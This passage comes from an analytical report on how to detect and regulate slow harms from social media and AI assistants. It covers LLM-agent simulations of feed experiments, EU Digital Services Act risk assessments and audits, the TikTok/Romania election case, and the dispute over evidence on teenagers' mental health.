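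Simulated groups have predicted the direction of effects fairly well. Zhu and colleagues had AI agents discuss foreign-policy decisions in small groups, and the effects pointed the same way as in human groups in five of six comparisons. That is encouraging, but guessing each direction by coin toss would do at least as well about 11% of the time. *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents* (2025) describes a simulation of Facebook's voting experiment that also got the direction right but tended to exaggerate the effects. The simulation also reproduced spillover between users.

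*Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (Li, Wertz and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing a simulation against a real feed experiment. The team showed feeds of 40 posts to 13,835 agents, added two or four news posts to some feeds, and compared the results with a YouTube experiment that had increased the share of news in people's recommendations. The two experiments added different amounts of news, so the team divided the increase in news's share of engagement by the increase in its share of the feed.

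| Experiment | Increase in share of feed (points) | Increase in share of engagement (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, two news posts added | 4.93 | 6.55 | 1.33 |
| Simulation, four news posts added | 9.86 | 10.98 | 1.11 |
| Real people on YouTube | 11.99 | 16.29 | 1.36 |

An agent that reacted to posts at random would score 1, because news would make up the same share of its reactions as of its feed. Although the ratios look similar, the result for four posts is closer to 1 than to the human ratio. The comparison is also between likes and follows on a simulated Twitter and videos watched on YouTube, and the team made it after the real results were available.

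Li, Wertz and colleagues found a much larger effect from moving news to the top of the feed, but they warn that this could be an artefact. Without any intervention, 70% of the agents' reactions went to the first three posts. People also pay more attention to the top of a feed, but they scroll. An agent instead receives all 40 posts as one long text and may overlook those in the middle.

### Forecasting a trial in advance

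The strongest evidence from forecasts made without access to the results comes from a method that doesn't simulate people. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave language models the plans for economics studies, mostly randomised trials, and asked them to estimate the effects. To make sure the models hadn't learned the answers, she used results released after their training data ended. For 862 effects from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for a forecast based on the average effect in the other papers.

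This is impressive, but half the forecasts were off by more than 0.053 SD, which is about twice the fall in polarisation in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. The result also doesn't validate simulated societies, because the model predicted a number from a plan without simulating a society.

No simulated society appears to have passed an equivalent test by predicting the results of a real feed experiment in advance. Li, Wertz and colleagues recommend such a test, which could work like this:

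1. Researchers choose a trial that has not yet produced results and language models whose training data ended before it began.
2. A separate team simulates the trial using the participants' initial survey answers and a sample of their feeds.
3. Before the trial ends, the team publishes the predicted direction and size of each effect, with margins of error and results from several models and prompts.
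4. The researchers compare these predictions with the real effects and with simpler forecasts, such as no effect, the average of earlier trials, or a language model's estimate from the trial plan.

A simulation can predict the direction of every effect correctly and still be useless for deciding whether an effect is large enough to matter. The five rankings in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge reduced polarisation by 0.011 to 0.044 standard deviations (SD). A simulation that predicted all five directions correctly but tripled the size of each effect would be off by 0.053 SD on average, compared with 0.026 SD for a forecast of no effect.

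The real effects are also uncertain, so one trial would rarely show which method is better. Researchers would need to combine many predictions and include trials where they expect larger effects. The Bradford trial of limits on pupils' social media use could be one of the first trials used, since its results are not yet known.

Trials that test for hysteresis would be especially informative, since a simulation that predicted it would have captured something that many ordinary trials miss. But success over a few weeks would still be weak evidence that a simulation can predict ten years ahead, because each round starts from the results of the last, so small errors can accumulate.

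## What must companies assess by law, and what have the assessments found?

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms to assess every year how their services might harm society, including public debate and elections. Platforms have published three rounds of reports since 2024. The first two rounds show a lot about how companies think about these harms but contain very few measurements of them.

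### Four duties and the evidence they yield

The DSA's strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. The European Commission, the EU's executive, decides which services qualify and enforces the rules. Peers (2026) summarises the duties in *Digital Services Act*, and four of them matter most for detecting slow harms.

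| Article | Duty | Evidence it can yield |
|---|---|---|
| 34 | The company assesses the systemic risks of its service every year | The company's own account of what could go wrong |
| 35 | It takes "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against those risks | A list of measures and the company's view of how well they work |
| 37 | It hires an independent auditor every year | An outside opinion on whether the company met its duties |
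| 40 | It gives data to researchers who qualify | Independent measurements of what people saw and did |

Article 34 covers "actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes", as well as serious harm to people's mental wellbeing. The word "foreseeable" means a company can't wait for proof of damage before it considers a risk, which matters for slow harms. A company must carry out an extra assessment before it launches a feature likely to have a critical impact on these risks. Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* gives the example of TikTok Lite Rewards, which TikTok withdrew from the EU after overlooking this step.

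If the Commission finds a breach, it can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover and order changes. The company can avoid a fine by making binding commitments first.

Article 34 may prompt a company to consider risks early, but the public may wait more than a year for any warning in the assessment. The Commission designated X as a very large platform in April 2023 and received X's first risk assessment that September. X published a redacted version 14 months later, on 27 November 2024. That was the legal deadline, which falls three months after the audit ends.

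### What the companies reported

The first 19 services published their reports in November 2024. Companies typically rate each risk twice, once as if they had no safeguards and once with their safeguards. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (Watolla, 2026) reports that Meta put hate speech on Facebook in tier 4 before safeguards and tier 2 after them, and that Pinterest rated the risk of illegal content as medium before and low after. The ratings are hard to compare because Snapchat grades severity on three levels, Meta and TikTok use five, and Google has no scale.

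The gap between the two ratings is in effect Meta's estimate of how much worse hate speech on Facebook would be without its safeguards. Unless Meta tests that estimate, for example by comparing regions that get a safeguard at different times, the two-tier fall is only an opinion.

In *Beyond Disinformation*, Reich and Calabrese (2025) examined what six of the services had written about public debate. Meta had counted 122 risks across its problem areas, but its reports dealt mostly with harmful behaviour such as hate speech and fraud, and those for Facebook and Instagram were nearly identical. Google mentioned polarisation but concentrated on false claims about elections. TikTok did not explicitly address polarisation or echo chambers. X discussed its 2020 research on amplification, apparently the Twitter holdout study, which is the kind of evidence these reports otherwise lack. Reich and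 Calabrese accuse X of misinterpreting and dismissing this research.

Two campaign groups, the Civil Liberties Union for Europe and the European Partnership for Democracy, judged the second round, in November 2025, to be little better. Their *From First to Second Iteration* (2026) rated reports from Meta, Google, LinkedIn, TikTok and X on four benchmarks, using a five-point scale from "very weak" to "very strong". Of the 20 ratings, seven were "limited", twelve "weak" and one "very weak". The companies still blamed risks mainly on "bad actors", such as foreign governments and networks of fake accounts, and gave much less attention to their own ranking systems. They listed many safeguards but published no baseline figures, outcome measures or comparisons with alternatives.

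These ratings measure how well a company explains itself, so a poor one doesn't show that its platform does more harm. The groups also chose the benchmarks, although they based them on Articles 34 and 35. The companies have reason to worry about bad actors. Quaritsch, in *How has the DSA performed in protecting election integrity?*, notes widespread reports of covert influence campaigns and other deceptive behaviour in recent elections in Romania, Germany and Poland. But a report that covers only bad actors will miss most slow harms, which can occur without anyone manipulating the feed, as when the insult outranked the holiday photo in the earlier example.

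The platforms' best defence is that nobody has told them what a good assessment looks like. EFF, an American digital rights group, calls the DSA's risk categories vague and warns that they could lead to the removal of lawful speech or be misused for political ends. It also accepts that services as different as a shop and a social network need some freedom in how they assess risk. Some of the duties also conflict. Platforms must protect free expression, among other rights, so X had a legal basis for treating content moderation as a risk in itself.

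Regulators have done little to clarify what the law requires. The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, published an overview of risks and safeguards in 2025. Watolla points out that it didn't judge whether the safeguards worked or identify best practices, although the Digital Services Act (DSA) calls for best practices. Without a benchmark, a company that found its feed showed one party's posts to twice as many people as a rival's would not know whether it had broken the law. Quaritsch notes that the DSA doesn't oblige platforms to give candidates balanced reach.

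A third round of reports came out in late 2026. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes such documents as "legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand". Its publisher, Tech Policy Press, has built a searchable library so that outsiders can compare them across companies and years.

### Why the auditors said so little

Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. Albert read all 19 and found that the auditors had mostly checked procedure. They looked at whether a company had documented its process, matched each risk to a safeguard, and completed its paperwork as the law requires. Most of their opinions on Articles 34 and 35 were positive, some with comments. A positive opinion is evidence that a company did its paperwork, but not that its feed is harmless.

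Only X received negative opinions on these articles. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, found that X had not properly examined how its ranking system, moderation, advertising and use of data affected systemic risks. X said it had assessed the data risks separately but couldn't produce the document. X also had a policy of leaving more borderline posts up while limiting their spread. FTI criticised X for counting this policy only as a safeguard, because FTI thought it could also be a source of risk. These are serious failings in how X carried out its assessment, but FTI did not measure whether X had made anyone's politics more hostile.

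Auditors gave no opinion on whether four other services (AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok) met the central risk duties, because the Commission was already investigating them. A European association of accounting firms had advised its members to hold back in such cases because the Commission might have evidence the auditor hadn't seen. Albert suspects that auditors also feared legal trouble if the Commission later contradicted them. Both concerns are understandable, particularly in the first year of a law with no settled standards, but the audits therefore lack an opinion on these duties for the companies that regulators most suspect.

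X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, citing the Commission's investigation and uncertainty about what the law requires. For the second round it hired another firm, BDO, which belongs to the association and gave no opinion on the duties under investigation. The DSA allows companies to change auditors, and some other EU rules require it, but an auditor has less reason to be frank when it knows a client can go elsewhere.

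### Who gets to see the evidence

Outsiders have sought fuller evidence by requesting data and the original reports. On 26 September 2023, 12 days after X sent the Commission its first risk assessment, a journalist requested a copy. The Commission refused without examining which parts were sensitive. It argued that disclosure would harm X's commercial interests and the Commission's investigation, and make companies reluctant to cooperate. It later added that public reactions might interfere with the auditors' work.

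The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* (2025) called the blanket refusal maladministration. The DSA requires companies to publish these reports even during an investigation, so the Ombudsman considered it unreasonable to presume a whole report confidential. She recommended that the Commission assess X's report individually and give as much access as possible, including to passages X had blacked out. The Ombudsman issued a final decision in May 2026, but she can't force the Commission to comply.

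Article 40 gives researchers a way to get data from platforms, which may be more useful than a report. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide by the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, describes two routes. Researchers can ask a company directly for data that is already public, such as posts. For data that only the company holds, they must apply to a national regulator and meet seven criteria, including independence from commercial interests, secure storage, and a request no larger than the research needs. The regulator in the country where the platform is based decides, and for most large platforms that country is Ireland.

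The second route could fill some of the gaps described earlier. Researchers have asked for results from platforms' own A/B tests, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), a summary of a talk by the social scientist Katrin Weller. Such data might let outsiders measure how a ranking change affects millions of randomly assigned people.

So far researchers have gained very little from this route. It opened on 28 October 2025, and regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Bruns reports that regulators had approved none by mid-September 2026. Researchers have had some success with requests for public data, but companies disagree about what counts as public. Quaritsch writes that X has continued to reject requests about elections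 despite losing in court and being fined €40 million.

Strict checks are reasonable when the data could reveal people's private behaviour. But nearly 11 months without an approval is a long time for a system meant to detect risks early, especially since a study can begin only once the data arrives.

### TikTok and Romania's 2024 election

The best-known test of these duties began in November 2024, when Călin Georgescu, an ultranationalist candidate, unexpectedly won the first round of Romania's presidential election. Local groups accused TikTok of amplifying posts that favoured him. Romania's intelligence services described a coordinated campaign involving more than 25,000 TikTok accounts, and some influencers had promoted a candidate without disclosing that they were paid to do so. In December the constitutional court annulled the result, and the Commission opened formal proceedings against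 TikTok. It is investigating whether TikTok did enough to prevent manipulation of its ranking system, and how the company handled political advertising and paid political content.

EFF found that TikTok's risk assessment devoted eight pages to elections and public debate. Those pages defined the risk in terms of false information and did not mention coordinated fake accounts or the manipulation of recommendations. The report did describe the removal of foreign influence campaigns, as Reich and Calabrese note, but gave no figures on how well TikTok enforced its ban on political advertising. KPMG, the auditor, gave no opinion because the Commission already had two investigations open.

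Two computer scientists and a legal scholar applied for data through Article 40 on the day the route opened, to study how paid influencers and live streams had spread political content on TikTok. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don't succeed*, recount how the Irish regulator refused the request in February 2026, finding that it failed five of the seven criteria. The team had not proved that its members worked at universities, because it sent documents in the wrong language. They accept much of the blame and still regard Article 40 as a valuable tool, but they advise other researchers to treat an application as a legal procedure and involve their university's lawyers from the start.

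TikTok reported banning more than 26,000 accounts in one network and, in 2024, removing six covert networks aimed at Romanian audiences. These figures support the claim that someone tried to manipulate the platform, but they don't show how many voters saw the posts because of TikTok's ranking or how many changed their vote. The Commission can find a breach without proving either point, because the test under the DSA is whether TikTok properly assessed and reduced a foreseeable risk. Its decision would therefore not establish whether TikTok swung the election, whichever way it ruled.

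The Commission had still not reached a decision in October 2026. That month, a spokesman said it was asking TikTok for a large amount of information and that other European elections might supply further evidence, according to DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026). The case involved a sudden, conspicuous event, and investigators had an intelligence file and a court ruling to start from. They would have much less to start from if hostility rose gradually.

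No DSA fine so far has punished a company for harming public debate. Fines had reached €870 million by 9 December 2026, with 86% of that imposed on the shopping sites AliExpress and Temu (Scott, 2026, *EU’s Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise*). The rest was X's €120 million fine over transparency in December 2025. The investigation into how X manages systemic risks was still open when Albert wrote.

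In a separate case that comes closer to addressing slow harms, the Commission announced on 6 November 2026 a preliminary finding that TikTok's feed could draw people into a "rabbit hole" of similar videos and expose children and vulnerable users to harmful content. Newsring's *TikTok riscă amendă de 6% din cifra de afaceri pentru practici periculoase* (2026) reports that this was the first time the Commission had concluded that a social network's recommendation system might break the DSA. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). If the Commission confirms them, its decision could supply one of the missing benchmarks, because the Commission would have to explain what counts as an adequate safeguard against repeated exposure. In December the Commission began a six-week consultation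 on how well the DSA has worked.

### Do AI laws cover slow harms?

The DSA now also covers AI assistants. In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to its list, along with Reddit and the gaming platform Roblox. It classed ChatGPT as a search engine because the law has no category for very large AI services. X had four months after its designation to comply, so OpenAI's first risk assessment should be due around December 2026. If the assessment takes as long to be published as X's did, it will be public in about March 2028.

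The EU's AI Act regulates the models behind such services. It defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models, and the definition includes effects on public health, fundamental rights and "society as a whole". Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Act gave the Commission power to enforce them from August 2026. Models on the market by August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

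The definition is broad enough to include a slow harm, but the Act's voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, has a narrower focus. It names four risks that signatories must always assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over AI
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale

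The last comes closest to the harms discussed here, and Google's persuasion trials are one way to test for it. An unintended, gradual narrowing of opinion or a slow loss of contact between friends would fit that category poorly. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to society, but they decide which ones qualify, much as platforms do under the DSA. The duty to report serious incidents won't help with harms that never produce such an incident.

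American state laws on frontier AI (the most capable models) barely cover slow harms. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. It defines these as risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. An assistant that made 100 million people slightly lonelier would fall outside this definition, however large the total harm. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also focuses on catastrophic risks and safety incidents.

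California's separate law on companion chatbots, SB 243, comes closer. Operators must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and at least every three hours they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. From July 2027 they must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. That count could reveal a sudden change at one company. But like a count of complaints, it isn't a rate, and it would also rise if the company got better at noticing distress.

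## How much evidence is enough to act?

The Digital Services Act requires platforms to reduce foreseeable risks, but it doesn't specify how probable a harm must be before a remedy is worth its downsides. Researchers disagree about this, most openly over social media and teenagers' mental health. The two sides accept many of the same facts and differ mainly over what counts as proof and how much harm a mistake would do.

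### Minimum viable evidence

In *Fixing the science of digital technology harms*, Orben and Matias (2025) argue that science can no longer keep up with the products it has to assess. Companies spend too little on safety research, so the work falls to university scientists who lack money and data. Good evidence then arrives late or not at all. That weakens regulators, which leaves companies with even less reason to pay for research.

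One proposed answer is "minimum viable evidence". According to the University of Cambridge, where Orben, one of its proponents, works, policymakers would agree on a lower threshold of evidence for starting to test remedies, instead of waiting for proof that a product causes harm. Panels of affected people or "science courts" of experts who make rapid assessments could set the threshold. It would fall further if a company failed to support independent research and kept its own safety tests secret. This would shift part of the burden of proof to the company, which could no longer benefit from a lack of evidence it had helped create.

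The proposal lowers the evidence threshold only for testing a remedy. A test can also provide evidence about the harm. For example, if hiding like counts made teenagers less anxious, the counts were probably contributing to their anxiety.

Orben is more cautious about young children. In BOLD's *What's the recommended screen limit for young children*, she writes that restricting AI toys might deprive some children of help with language, but waiting for better evidence might expose children to inappropriate content or confuse them about how people interact. She would limit exposure when the possible risks are significant and nobody has shown a benefit, because early childhood can't be repeated. She calls this a judgement about acceptable risk that science alone can't make.

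### The dispute over teenagers

Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch of New York University make the best-known case for stricter limits. In *Social media is harming adolescents* (2026), they argue that social media is not reasonably safe for teenagers who use it in the ordinary way and, separately, that its spread in the early 2010s helped to cause the later rise in teenage mental illness. They admit that the second claim is harder to prove.

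They ask readers to decide, as a civil jury would, whether harm is more likely than not. Their seven lines of evidence are the views of young people, the views of the adults around them, companies' internal documents, one-time surveys, studies that follow the same people over time, trials in which people use social media less, and natural experiments.

Andrew Przybylski of Oxford and the psychologist Candice Odgers are among the leading sceptics. Odgers argued in *Nature* in 2024 that when studies find a link over time between social media use and mental health problems, it is because young people who already have such problems use social media more, or differently. *From social media to artificial intelligence* (Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues, 2025), which Przybylski co-wrote, blames flaws in past research for a "misunderstanding of social media harms" and aims to avoid repeating them with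 AI.

The UK Government's *Feasibility Study of Methods and Data to Understand the Impact of Smartphones* (2025) is a good guide to the common ground, since Orben and Przybylski were among its authors and Rausch was a peer reviewer. It found a small but consistent link between more time on social media and poorer mental health among teenagers. It also said that harms to individuals, such as sexual exploitation and distress from bullying, need urgent attention. But only one of the seven earlier reviews it examined was high quality, and it found no experiments testing whether reducing healthy adolescents' time on social media changed their mental health. The Bradford trial could help provide that evidence.

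Two American reports gave opposite advice about social media based on similar evidence. In 2023 the Surgeon General's office said there was not enough evidence to conclude that social media was sufficiently safe for young people, and it called for tighter limits on access. The National Academies later said the research did not support the conclusion that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level, and advised against broad restrictions. These findings can both be true because the Surgeon General's office was looking for proof of safety, while the National Academies were looking for proof of harm.

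Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026), in *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care*, compared these reports with advice from the American Psychological Association. Of the 617 journal articles they cited between them, only four appeared in all three. Among the 355 articles about social media, 17% used methods that could plausibly support a claim about cause. (This may be too harsh, because at least 68 of the 127 reviews fell outside the 17%, and a review of randomised trials can support such a claim.)

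Some citations didn't support the text at all. For example, the association cited a study of self-control among Mexican-American teenagers to support its statement that infinite scroll is particularly risky for young people, but the study drew no conclusions about social media.

### Which studies each side discounts

Haidt and Rausch discount several null results because the analyses combine different outcomes or breaks of different lengths. Jeff Hancock and others pooled 226 studies and found almost no correlation between social media use and overall wellbeing (0.01), but the correlation was 0.13 for depression alone and 0.18 for anxiety. Chris Ferguson pooled 27 experiments and found that using social media less had an average benefit of 0.088 standard deviations (SD), with a confidence interval that included zero. When other researchers reanalysed his data, breaks of less than a week made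 people feel worse by 0.175 SD and longer ones made them feel better by 0.156 SD.

It is reasonable to separate depression from general wellbeing, and a two-day break from a three-week one. But anyone who divides data after seeing the overall result has many chances to find a division that supports their view. The correlations are also modest. A correlation of 0.13 means social media use accounts for less than 2% of the variation in depression.

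Haidt and Rausch put more weight on a later analysis of 32 trials, in which cutting back reduced depression by 0.19 SD and anxiety by 0.28 SD and improved wellbeing by 0.22 SD. They calculate that an improvement of 0.22 SD would reduce the share of young adults with probable depression by about a third. The arithmetic is right, but the trials averaged only about 170 people each, and small trials tend to exaggerate effects if researchers publish mainly the successful ones. The much larger trial of leaving Facebook found an effect of 0.06 SD, which by the same calculation would reduce the share by about a tenth.

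Sceptics discount the surveys because teenagers are poor judges of their own screen time and heavy users may differ from light users in other ways. They also doubt the trials, since people who give up social media still live among people who use it. Haidt and Rausch cite the same fact as a reason to think the trials understate the harm.

The two sides also disagree about the studies that follow teenagers over time. Haidt and Rausch say the three studies Odgers cited don't support her claim. They point to research on a large group of American children in which increases in social media use predicted later depression, but earlier symptoms did not predict later use. The UK Government study found some evidence for that order, though the strength of the evidence varied, and even a clear order wouldn't prove that social media use causes depression.

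The natural experiments mostly compare places that got fast internet at different times. In Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States, mental health worsened after the rollout, especially among young women. Some of these studies used hospital records, which don't depend on people's own accounts. Fast internet brought much more than social media, though, and one American study found that it improved wellbeing, apparently because it helped local economies.

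### What the World Happiness Report adds

The chapters by Haidt and Rausch and by Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski appeared in *World Happiness Report 2026* (Helliwell, Layard and colleagues, 2026), an annual study of wellbeing around the world. The editors asked Haidt and Rausch to set out their case, then invited other researchers to contribute.

Some of the new evidence supports the case for harm. In a survey of 15-year-olds in 47 countries, girls in Western Europe who used social media for more than seven hours a day rated their lives almost a full point lower, out of ten, than girls who used it for less than an hour. Another study, of 30 European countries, found that internet use became more harmful to a person's wellbeing as social media became more common among their peers, which is what we would expect to see if there were a large global effect.

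But outside Western Europe, the gap was about half as large for girls and close to zero for boys. Latin American countries have both heavy social media use and high youth wellbeing, and in the Middle East and North Africa youth wellbeing has not fallen. Among girls in Britain and Ireland, moving from a low to a high sense of belonging at school went with a gain in life satisfaction four times as large as moving from high to low social media use did.

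Young people who use social media for less than an hour a day report higher wellbeing than those who don't use it at all (Wellbeing Research Centre, 2026). Light use may do some good, or those who don't use it may differ in other ways.

The editors conclude that heavy social media use is "an important part of the explanation" for the fall in youth wellbeing in some countries. Their international chapter is more cautious, because teenagers use social media in similar ways everywhere, and the stronger links between use and wellbeing in Western Europe and English-speaking countries don't account for the large falls there.

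### When do imperfect studies add up?

Haidt and Rausch's argument relies on triangulation, combining several kinds of evidence with different weaknesses so that no single error can explain them all. The classic example is smoking. In 1950 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared 649 men with lung cancer with 649 other male hospital patients. Two of the men with cancer were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the others. Sick people may misremember their habits, so Doll and Hill then asked about 40,000 British doctors how much they smoked and tracked who died of lung cancer. Smokers died of it far more often. Other scientists produced tumours in mice with tobacco tar, a result that differences in human lifestyle could not explain.

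The statistician Ronald Fisher objected that a gene might both incline people to smoke and give them cancer. Jerome Cornfield and others replied in 1959 that smokers had about nine times the risk of non-smokers. To explain the whole difference, Fisher's gene would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers, and nobody knew of anything like it.

The same reply is much weaker for social media. In a study of 10,904 British 14-year-olds, girls who used it for at least five hours a day were 2.65 times as likely to meet the criteria for depression as girls who used it for less than an hour. An unhappy home life could explain the whole difference if it were a strong cause of depression and about three times as common among heavy users, which is easy to imagine.

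Triangulation also fails if all the sources share a bias. Suppose someone starts with even odds that social media is harmful, and each of seven lines of evidence is twice as likely to appear if it is harmful as if it isn't. If the lines are independent, the odds rise to 128 to 1, a probability of more than 99%. If a single bias could have produced all seven, they count as one line, and the odds are only 2 to 1, or 67%.

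Haidt and Rausch call their seven lines of evidence independent, but several may share a bias. Parents, teachers and teenagers have all heard for years that social media is harmful, which could influence their answers. People in the trials know whether they have cut back, and they report their own moods. Many of the internal documents summarise what users told the companies. The combined evidence is therefore stronger than any one line but weaker than seven independent lines would be. Hospital records and trials that change a feed without the user's knowledge would add more than another opinion survey.

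### Who controls the evidence

Both sides also depend on an industry that can influence what they learn. In 2020 Meta ran an experiment called Project Mercury, in which users randomly chosen and asked to leave Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. According to Haidt and Rausch, Meta called off further work and dismissed the findings as tainted by the "existing media narrative". The public learned of the experiment in November 2025, through a lawsuit. Meta's objection is fair, since it raises the same problem of shared bias, but the company could have designed a better test instead of stopping.

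*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes how companies can distort science without fraud, for example by applying different standards to good and bad news. Meta's researchers accepted a p-value below 0.1 as evidence that Facebook improved wellbeing. In the joint project on the 2020 election, leaving the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%, with a p-value of 0.015. Correcting for multiple tests raised the p-value to 0.076, so the team reported no significant effect. The correction is good practice, but a reader who sees only the conclusions will think the evidence of benefit is stronger than the evidence of influence on votes.

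Companies can also affect a field by choosing whom to fund. If they support scientists whose methods tend to find little harm, those scientists will publish more and gain influence, even if they are all honest. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suspect that many recipients don't disclose such support. They counted more than 1,000 people whom Meta says it has funded, but only 472 papers in which independent academics acknowledge its money. This is weak evidence, since a count of people can't be compared directly with a count of papers.

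Access to data can limit what outside researchers study. In a current project, Meta will give four outside teams data about its teenage users, but the teams cannot study what content those teenagers saw. Meta's own research had found that "eating disorder adjacent" material made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body image problems saw, compared with 3.3% for others. The outside teams could correctly find that time on the platform has little effect and still miss harm from particular content.

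This supports Orben and Matias's view that a company shouldn't benefit from withholding evidence, though it doesn't prove that any particular null result is wrong. Secrecy is only a weak sign of guilt, because companies also have to protect users' privacy. The better argument for acting on less evidence is that it would give companies a reason to share what they know.

### A rule for deciding

A simple rule from decision theory shows how the strength of the evidence and the cost of a mistake fit together. Let *p* be the probability that a system is harmful and that a proposed remedy would work. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm, meaning what people lose if they adopt the remedy needlessly. Let *M* be the cost of a miss, meaning what they lose by going without a remedy that would have helped. The expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *F* from acting and *p* × *M* from waiting. Acting is better when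 the first is smaller, which gives:

act if *p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, the standard in a civil trial. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold is 10 ÷ 11, or about 91%, which is closer to the standard in a criminal trial.

The invented figures below illustrate the rule for two remedies for teenagers. In the first, a platform turns off video autoplay by default. The second is a ban on accounts for under-16s, like the one Australia introduced in December 2025.

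| | Autoplay off by default | Ban for under-16s |
|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented if the remedy works | 10 | 80 |
| Cost of the remedy, whether or not it works | 1 | 40 |
| Cost of a false alarm (*F*) | 1 | 40 |
| Cost of a miss (*M*) | 10 − 1 = 9 | 80 − 40 = 40 |
| Threshold for acting | 10% | 50% |

If *p* is 30% for both remedies, the evidence justifies turning off autoplay but not the ban. The ban could prevent eight times as much harm, but it costs 40 times as much. Autoplay is also easy to restore if the change turns out to be pointless, so a false alarm would do little damage. If better evidence raised *p* to 60%, both remedies would be justified, and the ban would have the larger expected benefit.

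People who agree about the evidence can still disagree about a ban because they disagree about its downsides. Haidt and Rausch think the main downside is that children wait a few years to open accounts. If that makes the downside 10 instead of 40, the threshold falls to 12.5%, and a 30% probability is more than enough. They could therefore argue for a ban with much weaker evidence than the "more likely than not" standard they ask readers to apply.

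Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski cite experts who warn that strict age limits could hurt young people who benefit from contact online, while leaving the real causes of harm in place. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre (2026) went further, saying that restrictive policies "may cause more harm than good". Studies of what teenagers lose under a ban could settle this part of the dispute, but more studies of whether social media causes depression won't.

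The case for acting also depends on whether the remedy will work. Suppose social media is 60% likely to be harmful, but a ban has a 50% chance of working because many children would get round it. Then *p* is 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%, which is again too low to justify the ban in the table. The Prudence Trust's *Smartphone and Social Media Interventions* (2026) notes that many proposed remedies, from apps that help people change their habits to school policies, are "unevenly evidenced". Orben and Matias's plan to test remedies early would help whichever side is right about the harm.

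In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for addicting and harming a young woman (After Babel, *The Case Against Social Media*, 2026). The jury was deciding what happened to one person, so its verdict doesn't establish an average effect on millions of others.

### An alarm that weakened

Later evidence weakened the early warning that YouTube leads viewers to extremism. In the audits described earlier, recommendations did little to make political viewing more extreme. Banning recommendations in response to the warning would have been expensive. Outside audits and reversible changes to the ranking would have been easier to justify.

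But YouTube had changed its system in 2019, before those audits. Either the early alarm was exaggerated or the change worked, and the later results can't show which. Temporarily keeping some users on the old ranking could have helped researchers tell the difference. Therefore, when a company acts on an early warning that is serious but not urgent, it should introduce the remedy to some randomly chosen groups before others.
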